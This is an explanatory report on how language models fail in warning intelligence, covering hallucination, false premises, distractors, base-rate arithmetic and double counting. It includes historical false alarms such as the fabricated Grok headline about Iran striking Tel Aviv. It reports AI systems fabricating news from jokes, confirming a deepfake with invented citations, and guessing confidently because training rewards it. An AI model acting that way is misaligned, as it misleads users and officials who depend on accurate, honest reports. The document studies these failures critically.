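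The researchers treat 4 as the correct answer, which is debatable, because many people would reasonably suspect three competitors who meet and then raise their prices. A second part of the experiment is more informative. GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.55 when the researchers changed the order of events so that a connection made no sense, and rose to 6.98 when they added records that proved the connection. The model does respond to evidence, but it rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as proof, and an intelligence report needs to distinguish the two.

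Step-by-step reasoning helped, but the models' average was still 11 percent above the human average. Two stories are also weak support for a general claim, and a small DeepSeek model averaged 4.14, below the human average.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used numbers instead of stories. The researchers wrote 1,000 lists of patients in which people recovered just as often without a treatment as with it. They asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0. On average, GPT-4o mini answered 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. The researchers acknowledge that the models may simply avoid the ends of a scale, but that would hardly explain an average of 76. All three models are now old. The lists at least included the patients who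 recovered without treatment, whereas the model in Port Sorrel never sees the towns that lost GPS and had no fireworks.

### Why training rewards a guess

The model could have written that it did not know why people were posting. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain in two stages why models often give a confident false answer instead.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a model produces false output at least roughly twice as often as it errs on the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, such as the birthdays of obscure people or the date of Port Sorrel's harbor festival. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about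 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

The second stage is the later training that turns this model into a useful assistant. Developers measure progress with tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

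One proposal is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure, a correct answer should earn 1 point, a wrong answer should lose 9, and declining to answer should score 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9.

Other researchers put more weight on the people who rate a model's answers during training. These raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so the model learns to sound sure. Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply to such claims that a program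 would never hallucinate if it gave answers from a list of known ones and otherwise responded "I don't know". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In a warning system, that response would be much less harmful than other hallucinations.

### An instruction that presupposes a threat

The instruction in the example asks for evidence that hostile forces are preparing an attack, which assumes that they are. Similar wording has a large effect in experiments. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested several models on about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for a report with supporting evidence. With reasoning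 switched on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 percent when the user demanded a report.

The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 43 percent, the model's reasoning left out contrary evidence, picked only evidence that fit the claim, or misrepresented facts. About 12 percent contained fabrication, nearly always after a request or demand for a report. An analyst who asks a model for a threat report is using the kind of prompt that produced the worst results in this study.

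A user can also wrongly assume that the material covers a subject. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked models to summarize the information on a topic in a set of documents that never discussed it. GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway about 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 44 percent of the time. In *TofuEval* (2024), a test using transcripts of conversations, most models added information from outside the text when a transcript barely mentioned the topic.

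Larger models have a fairly good sense of when an answer is likely to be right, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. But *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that this does not carry over to questions that rest on a false assumption. It tested five models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of them with a false premise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' confidence scored only 0.49 to 0.58 at separating sound questions from faulty ones. A confidence figure on the Port Sorrel report would probably be a poor guide to whether the instruction made sense, so the system could not rely on it to flag the answer.

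### The right explanation among hundreds of wrong ones

Suppose one of the 330 posts is a notice from the town council: "Fireworks over the naval base at 8:30, expect loud explosions". It passed the filter because it contains the word "explosions". A person who read it would realize at once that the videos show fireworks, but the model has to find it among hundreds of posts that look like reports of an attack.

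Irrelevant text makes this kind of task harder, especially when it resembles the relevant text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unhelpful material to 2,766 questions from 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 without the added material. Its score was 9 percent lower than that with a random document, 20 percent lower with an unrelated chat and 38 percent lower with a passage written to look relevant. The passages written to look relevant are the most similar to the Port Sorrel posts, which all got through because each resembled a threat.

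A few posts that resemble signs of an attack may be enough to mislead a model. In a small experiment in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to retrieve one item from among 50 distractors. It always succeeded when none was easy to confuse with the target, but its accuracy fell to 67 percent with one such decoy and 33 percent with two. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the exact numbers are uncertain. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found the same pattern across several models and four question sets, with 200 questions per condition. The first tenth of the misleading passages caused a disproportionate share of the total loss in accuracy. A filter that removes most of the misleading posts may therefore help less than its developer expects.

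### How far newer models have improved

Newer models have become much better at rejecting bad questions, though unevenly. BullshitBench tests models with 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense, in fields such as finance, medicine and software. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Toward the end of that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70 percent of the time. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that Claude 4.5 and 4.6 did far better than all competitors among more than 80 models. *BullshitBench v2*, by the test's creator, petergpt, reports that the chat version of GPT-5.5, added in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. Three AI models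 grade the answers and agree about 80 percent of the time, so small differences mean little. But the gap between companies is large, which suggests that how often a model rejects bad questions depends on how its developer trains it as well as on how capable it is.

It is less clear that newer models have improved at judging connections. In the experiment by Mai and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated the coincidences as more connected than GPT-5 did, while the ratings from GPT-3.5, the oldest model tested, were close to the human average.

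The closest tests to warning intelligence come from cybersecurity. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) gave models 100 alerts from a computer network, half of them false. GPT-5 sorted 98 percent correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96 percent, far ahead of less capable models. In all four of its mistakes, Claude accepted a false alarm as real. On a second set of 35 alerts, GPT-5 sorted about 97 percent correctly and Claude 89 percent.

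Judging how serious a threat is seems harder. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, asked eight models to rate reports of cyber threats as low, medium or high, and compared the ratings with those of human experts. The models did poorly without special training and reached F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.58 with it. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model raises false alarms or misses real cases. The reports date from August 2025 or earlier, and the researchers used models from that period, so the best current ones might well do better. The task would still differ from sorting alerts, because records of network traffic often show whether an attack took place, while a threat level is partly a matter of opinion. Experts from different organizations may apply different standards.

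Language models are also weak at writing the finished report. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three stages of a cyber analyst's work: choosing which items matter, searching for more and drafting a report. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports results from a test with these three stages. Models produced usable drafts in the first two, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. The survey found no study in which a language model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which requires a source for every claim, reliable confidence levels, openly stated disagreements and human review.

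None of these tests requires a model to judge from a stream of mostly harmless posts whether an army is about to attack. A stronger model would probably write a better summary of Port Sorrel's 330 posts, and might well suggest fireworks. But it could recover the popcorn jokes and distant GPS complaints that earlier steps had removed only if it could search for them. With web access, it could look up the festival program, the film's release date and a space-weather bulletin within minutes. However, Lee and colleagues found that search tools and calculators improved a model's results when its material was clean but worsened them when the material contained distractions, because the model relied on whatever the tools returned.

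## Has social-media content ever set off a warning of attack?

There seems to be no confirmed public case in which an AI system turned unrelated posts into a warning that one state was about to attack another. Software has misread harmless posts as news of crime or violence, and officials have separately reacted to false stories about foreign threats. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because warning intelligence is secret. If an analyst dismisses a false alert within ten minutes, the public is unlikely to hear about it. The ship episode of 2026 became known only because people talked to CNN. Engadget's summary mentions open-source intelligence but no social-media posts.

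A complete example would meet four conditions. The nearest cases each meet some of them:

| Case | Were the posts genuine and harmless? | Did software make the error? | Was it about an attack by a state? | Did officials act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest over a Facebook greeting, 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Basketball story on X, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No sign of it |
| Headline about Iran on X, 2024 | No | Partly | Yes | No sign of it |
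| Alerts about US deaths in Iraq, 2023 | No | Unconfirmed | No, by a militia | Unconfirmed |
| Pakistani minister's nuclear reply, 2016 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Day of jihad" rumor, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |

### Harmless posts that software misread

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Because attackers had used bulldozers before, Israeli police concluded from the picture and the translation that he was planning an attack. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that they arrested him, realized their mistake during questioning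 and let him go. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest.

This is the best-documented case of a security force acting on a harmless post that software had garbled. It involved one man and one post, and the police made the connection themselves. A bulldozer on a building site is unremarkable, but next to the words "hurt them" it seemed to confirm a threat. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

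Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has made a mistake closer to the one in Port Sorrel, where a model merged unrelated posts into one threat. On April 16, 2024, after fans had written that Klay Thompson of the Golden State Warriors was "shooting bricks", basketball slang for missing badly, Grok reportedly produced a news story that he was under investigation for vandalizing homes in Sacramento with bricks. The story briefly reached fifth place on X's list of trending topics, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025). The Decoder reported that Grok also treated as fact a joke that month that New York's mayor would send thousands of police into the subway to shoot an earthquake.

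Both stories were silly enough that most readers would see they were false. A false report of troop movements, built in the same way from real posts, would be much more plausible. But Grok produced these stories for the public, using a model that is now old, so they are poor evidence of how often a current military system would make the same error.

### "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles"

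On April 4, 2024, X showed its users a headline reporting an Iranian attack on Israel that had not happened. X had just begun rolling out a new version of its Explore page, on which Grok wrote the headlines and summaries for trending topics. Human editors had done similar work until Musk laid them off after buying the company in 2022.

Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) reconstructs what probably happened. Many paying users posted the same copied text about an Iranian attack, along with a video of explosions. X's software detected the surge and created a page for the topic, and Grok wrote a headline from the posts. Mashable inferred these steps from the page and X's description of the feature, without access to X's records. The Decoder reports instead that Grok apparently relied on users' speculation about a possible attack. In Mashable's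 account Grok repeated a false claim, but in The Decoder's it turned guesses about the future into an event, which is much closer to inventing a threat from harmless posts.

Thomas (2024), in *No, Iran has not started attacking Tel Aviv*, used a reverse image search to show that the video was real footage of a Ukrainian missile strike on Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, in March 2024.

An Iranian attack was plausible at the time. Israel had struck the Iranian embassy in Damascus on April 1, killing two generals, and on the night of April 13 Iran launched several hundred drones and missiles at Israel, as SEE Check's *Misidentified Video* notes. The headline was still a false alarm, because Iran had not attacked by April 4 and the posts contained no information about a future attack. This is the closest known case involving two states, but there is no sign that either government took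 the headline seriously. Israeli officials could have checked it against their own radar or by direct observation in Tel Aviv.

### Did AI alerts report American deaths in October 2023?

The most direct claim that AI alerts have misled the US military comes from James Neufeld, who sells such alerts. In a November 2023 opinion piece in Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the American armed forces, he wrote that on October 23 AI-powered systems had warned military and political leaders that American service members had died in an attack on a base in the region. He said further checks showed that nobody had died, "averting a potential military response triggered by the false alert".

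Neufeld runs samdesk, a Canadian alerting company whose website compares its product with its competitors' and advertises human checks on the most serious alerts. In his article, he calls for alerts backed by "ground truth" and adds that systems offering this already exist. He had a commercial reason to dramatize other companies' mistakes, though someone in his business might also be among the first to notice them. He does not name the systems, the recipients or a source for the claim.

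Other reporting confirms part of his account. On Sunday, October 22, a group calling itself the Islamic Resistance in Iraq claimed to have killed two American soldiers and wounded six. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, told The National (2023) the same day that the reports of deaths were untrue. Iranian media and outlets linked to the militias had already spread the claim, according to Atlas News (2023). An alerting service that monitored such outlets could easily have picked it up.

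No one has independently confirmed that an AI system sent the alert or that anyone considered a military response to it. If the alert went out on October 23, it came after Central Command had publicly denied the deaths, though Neufeld may have been off by a day, or time zones may explain the gap. A rumor about a military's own casualties is among the easiest to check, because commanders can count their troops. The United States did bomb Iran-linked sites in Syria on October 26, but by then its forces in the region had been under real attack for more than a week.

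If the alert existed, its wording would matter a great deal. An alert shown in a Dataminr brochure (2024) describes tornado damage in Little Rock, Arkansas, and ends with "Local Source via Social Media". The label identifies the kind of source but not whether the claim is true. Similarly, an alert that a militia claimed to have killed two Americans would have been accurate. It would become a false alarm only if someone, or another piece of software, dropped the words "a militia claimed".

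That is more likely when software summarizes alerts as well as relaying them. In September 2026 Dataminr's chief executive, Ted Bailey, told Breaking Defense (2026) that NATO was about to start using the company's newest product inside its version of the Maven Smart System. The product's AI agents search for information, combine it and brief the user, and the product also makes predictions. Bailey was describing a product launch, so his interview isn't evidence of how accurate those briefings are.

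Neufeld's second example is the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza on October 17, 2023. He writes that posts and news reports blamed Israel and that AI systems passed alerts to officials around the world. Again, there is no independent evidence of the alerts. The explosion was real, but its cause was disputed. American intelligence agencies later judged that a stray Palestinian rocket was probably responsible, though some outside investigators disagree. Jordan canceled a summit with President Biden within hours of the blast, but its leaders could have seen the early reports on any news channel. Neufeld also cites the hospital as an example of how AI helps, because quick detection lets rescuers respond sooner.

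A better-documented false alarm the same week came from early warning systems, not social media. On October 18, the systems at Al Asad air base in Iraq indicated a possible threat, and personnel took shelter. No attack came, but an American contractor had a cardiac episode while sheltering and died, according to a Pentagon briefing the next day.

### When people drew the false conclusion

In December 2016 the website AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defense minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed it and wrote on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defense ministry replied on Twitter that the threat was fictitious.

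The story was fabricated, and no AI was involved. But unlike the examples from X, this case combined a supposed threat from another state with a public response by a senior official. The story should have been easy to reject, because it attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office in May of that year. Asif replied with a reminder of Pakistan's arsenal, but there is no public evidence that either country changed the readiness of its forces.

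American officials handled a false threat better in October 2023. Khaled Meshaal, a former leader of Hamas, had called for protests in the countries bordering Israel, but muddled coverage in the United States misreported this as a threat to attack American soil on October 13, a "day of jihad". Reason's *D.C. Police Worried That Fear of Terrorism Could Inspire More Terrorism* describes a bulletin that the D.C. Fusion Center, an intelligence-sharing office in Washington, issued on October 12. The center's analysts had no intelligence of a threat to the city, but they had seen posts by people who wanted to "counterattack" and thought these people might be dangerous.

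Similar offices in Idaho, North Dakota and California told officials that there was no credible threat. A landlord in Illinois still stabbed a Palestinian-American boy to death, believing he was fighting the "day of jihad". The analysts in Washington had understood that a false alarm can create a real danger even when the authorities know it is false. They also feared that the publicity might inspire Hamas supporters to attack Jewish institutions on the day itself, but no such attack happened.

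People can also draw false conclusions from correct data by misunderstanding what the data count. After Boko Haram abducted 276 schoolgirls from Chibok, Nigeria, in April 2014, the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight published maps of kidnappings in Nigeria using GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports around the world. The site treated each record as a separate kidnapping. But GDELT could record the same abduction many times as more outlets covered it, so part of the apparent rise in kidnappings was a rise in news coverage. When a report gave no location more specific than Nigeria, the software placed the event near the middle of the country, which could make an empty area look like a center of kidnapping. Researchers who knew the database objected, and FiveThirtyEight issued a correction.

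GDELT relied on news rather than social media, and the maps described past crimes, so this case was not a warning of attack. But it shows that the overcounting in the Port Sorrel example happens in practice and that professionals can miss it. An officer who used such a map to watch for violence would have seen an apparent surge whenever newspapers around the world reported more on Nigeria.

### Fabricated posts are a different problem

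Software that detects fakes would have found nothing wrong with the posts in Port Sorrel. With a fabricated post, by contrast, the analyst has to find out whether the pictured event happened. The Sevastopol video falls between these two cases because it paired authentic footage with a false caption. Software that looks for signs of AI generation would presumably have passed it, but a search for earlier copies exposed it.

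Fabricated posts were common when India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) describes AI-made satellite images, false footage of strikes and an audio clip in which a Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. The clip is the most worrying, because India's warning analysts look for nuclear alerts. Beaty argues that such posts could have increased the risk of escalation before fact-checkers debunked them, but gives no evidence that either government believed them.

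In the 2026 war with Iran, both sides and their supporters spread AI-made images and videos, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Fuel Misinformation During Middle East Conflict*. In March the AI Incident Database recorded a case involving fake pictures of captured American soldiers. Many people asked Grok whether an AI-generated video of a strike on Tel Aviv was real. Grok told one user that it was, citing Reuters, CNN and Euronews (Euronews, 2026), so the video seemed to that user to have three independent confirmations.

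Grok also made the opposite mistake, attributing genuine footage of the bombed school in Minab to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, according to DW. An analyst who trusted that answer would have dismissed evidence of a real strike.

A chatbot alone is therefore a doubtful way to check war footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had found this during the shorter war of June 2025. It analyzed more than 100,000 posts from the war's first three days in which users asked Grok about the conflict. According to MPR News (2025), Grok's answers became more consistent when it drew on Community Notes, X's system of user-written fact-checks, but it still contradicted itself.

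Fakes also make true reports harder to believe. Beaty cites what legal scholars call the "liar's dividend," which means that once people know fakes exist, they can dismiss real evidence as fake. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an American counterintelligence official similarly predicted that every source of information would become more suspect. A flood of fabricated posts can therefore lead warning analysts to miss real attacks as well as raise false alarms.

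### The 2018 workshop on nuclear early warning

The most detailed study of whether social-media posts could help start a nuclear war is *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), which reports the results of a one-day workshop in October 2018. Technology for Global Security wrote it with the Nautilus Institute and a Stanford University project. The report says it is "almost inevitable" that individuals, organizations and even states may start using social media to try to provoke nuclear attacks on their enemies. It predicts that these attempts will reach some of the people who assess warnings or command nuclear forces.

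The organizers assumed that no commander would launch nuclear weapons because of social media alone, but that a post could tip an assessment from "no attack underway" to "possible attack" when other signs were already ambiguous. Such signs are common. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. If a rumor of a launch spread during one of these, it could seem to confirm the sensor's warning. Officers would have little time to discover the mistake, because a missile can arrive within 10 to 15 minutes and the organizers estimate that detection, checking and a president's decision take at least 13.

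The workshop had some evidence that social-media posts reach the people concerned. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, displayed Twitter feeds on the same monitors as missile trajectories. The report acknowledges that outsiders do not know what part the feeds play in assessing threats.

Its other evidence is less direct. The organizers counted six instances between August 2017 and January 2018 in which social media played a role in conflicts in Asia and the Pacific that could have turned nuclear. Three were false alarms that social media amplified among the public, including the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii, which came from an official system. The other three concerned signs that the United States might be preparing to attack North Korea. The report does not describe a post changing the judgment of an early warning center in any of the six.

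The participants also drew on research into other kinds of harm online. One study found that 1,631 of Twitter's 313 million accounts had sent more than two-thirds of the antisemitic tweets aimed at journalists. This is good evidence that a small group can reach and frighten chosen targets. It is much weaker evidence that the same methods would work on officers who have radar and satellite data.

For the rest of the workshop, the participants looked for ways to stop an escalation in four invented crises set in 2021. In all four, trusted individuals on each side talked to each other. One group proposed an international organization that would use its own sensors to tell every government whether missiles were really in the air. These ideas came from a day of discussion, and the participants had no way to test them.

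The organizers admit their assumption that posts matter only at the margin "may not be sound". It is most doubtful for a country with few sensors. North Korea had no long-range warning system of its own, so its leaders might first learn of an approaching attack from Twitter or Facebook. In September 2017, false messages told people in South Korea that the United States was evacuating its civilians, which a government might do before starting a war. US forces in South Korea quickly denied it. It is not publicly known whether anyone in Pyongyang saw the messages or believed the denial.

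## Why are most warnings of a rare attack false, even from an accurate model?

Most warnings of a rare attack are false because quiet days vastly outnumber attacks. A model that wrongly warns of an attack on only a tiny share of quiet days will still raise more false alarms than there are attacks. Even a model that never mistook a film slogan for a threat would have this problem if it made other mistakes.

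Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. A hypothetical model raises an alarm on 99 percent of days when an attack is coming and on 0.1 percent of quiet days. In 100,000 days there will be, on average, one attack, which the model will almost certainly detect, and 99,999 quiet days, on which it will raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 1 in 101 alarms, or 1 percent, will be real.

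Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a warning system. This model is right on 99.9 percent of days, but a model that never raised the alarm would be right on 99.999 percent of them and would be useless. An officer who has just received an alarm needs to know what share of alarms are real. Even at 1 percent, the alarm is informative, because the chance of an attack is nearly a thousand times higher than before it. The officer has good reason to investigate, but should still expect the alarm to be false.

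### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not:

P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)]

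The vertical bar means "given". In the example, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 and the starting odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.0099, or 1 to 101. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*), so the probability is again about 1 percent.

The starting odds come from the base rate, which is how often attacks happen in general. This table shows the chance of an attack after an alarm for several base rates and two false-alarm rates, with the model still detecting 99 percent of attacks:

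| Daily chance of attack before the alarm | After an alarm, if 0.1% of quiet days set one off | After an alarm, if 1% of quiet days set one off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% |

The right-hand column may be more realistic. Computer security has had this problem for decades, and Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion-detection programs would need extremely low false-alarm rates. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raised a false alarm in about 1 in 100 harmless cases, and that rates as low as 1 in 1,000 were rare.

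A detection rate of 99 percent is also optimistic. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) measured early warnings of rare episodes in financial securities. A model detected 24 percent of the episodes at about one false alert per security per year, and more than 42 percent at about 1.6. Financial markets differ from military conflict, but they provide far more past examples to learn from than wars do.

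Base rates also affect how to read test results. In the cybersecurity test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted all 50 real alerts and 4 of the 50 false ones, so 93 percent of the alerts it accepted were real. With the same error rates and one attack in 100,000 days, it would accept about 8,000 false alerts for each real one.

The best language models can now do this arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated exact answers, and when they could also run code, they closely approximated the answers to problems that have no exact solution. But someone still has to supply the base rate and error rates, and to know which pieces of evidence are independent.

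### A thousand monitors

A monitor with a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent raises a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, or a little over two and a half years, so its operators might go a whole posting without one. A service that runs a thousand such monitors, one for each port, base or border crossing, will get about one false alarm a day if their errors are independent. The security expert Bruce Schneier roughly estimated that a system screening a population for terrorist plots would raise tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*.

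A service that requires many suspicious signs at once can still raise false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks each person for 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of showing. The chance that an innocent person shows 15 signs chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone with at least 15 signs of any kind will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average person shows five signs by accident and there are an enormous number of ways to reach 15. Similarly, the coincidence in Port Sorrel was striking for a single town, but it was almost certain to happen somewhere among 500 towns.

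### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that a second report warning of an attack arrives an hour after the alarm. If it comes from separate material and has the same error rates, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 990, from 0.0099 to 9.8, and the chance rises from about 1 percent to about 91 percent. If both reports are based on the same posts, the second adds no evidence and the chance is still about 1 percent, but an officer who treats the reports as independent will put it at about 91 percent.

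Given the first report, the correct factor for the second is the chance of getting it if there is an attack, divided by the chance of getting it if the first report was a false alarm. An automatic copy arrives in both cases, so its factor is 1. If a second analyst reads the same posts but would catch the mistake half the time, the factor is about 2, and the chance of an attack rises to about 2 percent.

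In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether language models make this adjustment. They gave the models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. When a source's three reports were bound to agree, they should have counted as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9. When reports from one source were only partly dependent, three that agreed should have counted as about 1.7 or 1.3 reports, depending on how closely they were linked.

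Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect answers to nearly all of the 2,976 questions when the prompt stated in numbers how the reports depended on each other. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, they did that well on 319 and 435 of 998 questions, respectively. Some loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had all the figures needed for an exact answer, but an intelligence officer rarely has those figures either. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were bound to agree, but it made the two strongest models worse whenever the extra reports contained some new information.

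News reports are often copies of one another, and weaker models readily accept the copies as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people. Phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, accepted 6 percent after one report and 71 percent after three. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once the note was added.

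The same researchers used software to search 200,000 news articles for copies and matched 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The software detected 92 percent of lightly edited copies but none that a language model had reworded. It would probably also miss an intelligence report that a chatbot had paraphrased from another.

### Why an alarm is most convincing in a crisis

If two states are in a crisis and the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 percent, the starting odds are 1 to 99. An alarm from the same model multiplies them by 990, to 10 to 1, so the probability that the alarm is true is about 91 percent. An officer should have doubted the same alarm a month earlier, before the crisis. Alarms are therefore most believable in a crisis, when forces are ready to fire and a mistaken response is most dangerous.

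Believing the alarm more in a crisis is reasonable if the 1 percent starting chance of an attack is right and the model errs as rarely as before. But a crisis fills social media with rumors, jokes about war and videos of convoys, so the false-alarm rate may well rise. If it rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of an attack after an alarm falls from 91 to 50 percent. The officer may also count the crisis twice, once in the starting chance and again in the alarm, if the model reacted to people posting about the crisis.

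American missile warning during the Cold War had a rule with a similar effect. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, on how the rule worked at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their 2013 study of accidental escalation. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely, and any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a tense period, the intelligence could already count as one of the two, so a single false alarm from a sensor could be enough to produce such a warning. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

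*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia might launch missiles over a false alarm. It assumes that the two countries have a crisis about once in 40 years, each lasting two to four weeks, so they are in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time. Yet these periods account for about half of the average estimated risk. This figure depends heavily on a guess about how leaders would respond to a top-level false alarm during a crisis. The researchers knew of no case in which this had happened, so they let the chance of a launch be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

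### When to act on an alarm

The decision to act depends on costs as well as on probability. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is coming, C_F the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed attack. Acting has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_F, since the loss arises only if the alarm is false. Waiting has an average cost of *p* × C_M. Acting is the better choice when *p* × C_M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_F, which rearranges to:

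*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

When *p* is 1 percent, as after an ordinary alarm in the example, acting makes sense only if acting on a false alarm would do less than about a hundredth of the harm of missing a real attack. Calling in an extra radar crew or moving aircraft into shelters easily meets that condition. If missing an attack would do 10,000 times as much harm as taking the precaution needlessly, the precaution makes sense once *p* exceeds only 0.01 percent. But if acting on a false alarm would be as bad as missing a real attack, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and if it would be nine times as bad, to 90 percent. A missile launch requires a high threshold because it could not be undone and could start a war when no attack was under way.

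C_M should include only the damage that acting would prevent. A nuclear counterattack does not stop missiles already in the air, so when the decision is whether to launch one, C_M is less than the total damage from the attack, and the threshold for launching is higher. Leaders who expect to lose their own missiles in the first strike will put C_M much higher.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor. They set the loss from a surprise strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert there at 0.00001. Their model gave Manila Bay a far higher chance of attack than Oahu. Even on December 6, 1941, the day before the Japanese attack, it put the chance of a strike on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 percent. Yet by the model's calculations, an alert for Oahu was already justified on December 2, when the chance was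 too small to show on the researchers' graph, because an alert would do so little harm compared with a surprise strike.

This is a good argument for precautions that cause little disruption, but weaker evidence that the model would have saved the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell knew the outcome, and they acknowledge that they based their estimates of the losses only on their own sense of history. Those estimates also imply that an alert is worthwhile once the chance of attack reaches about 1 in 100,000, the same as the daily chance in the invented example. A navy that faced that base rate and lost so little from each day on alert might as well stay on alert permanently, with or without an alarm.

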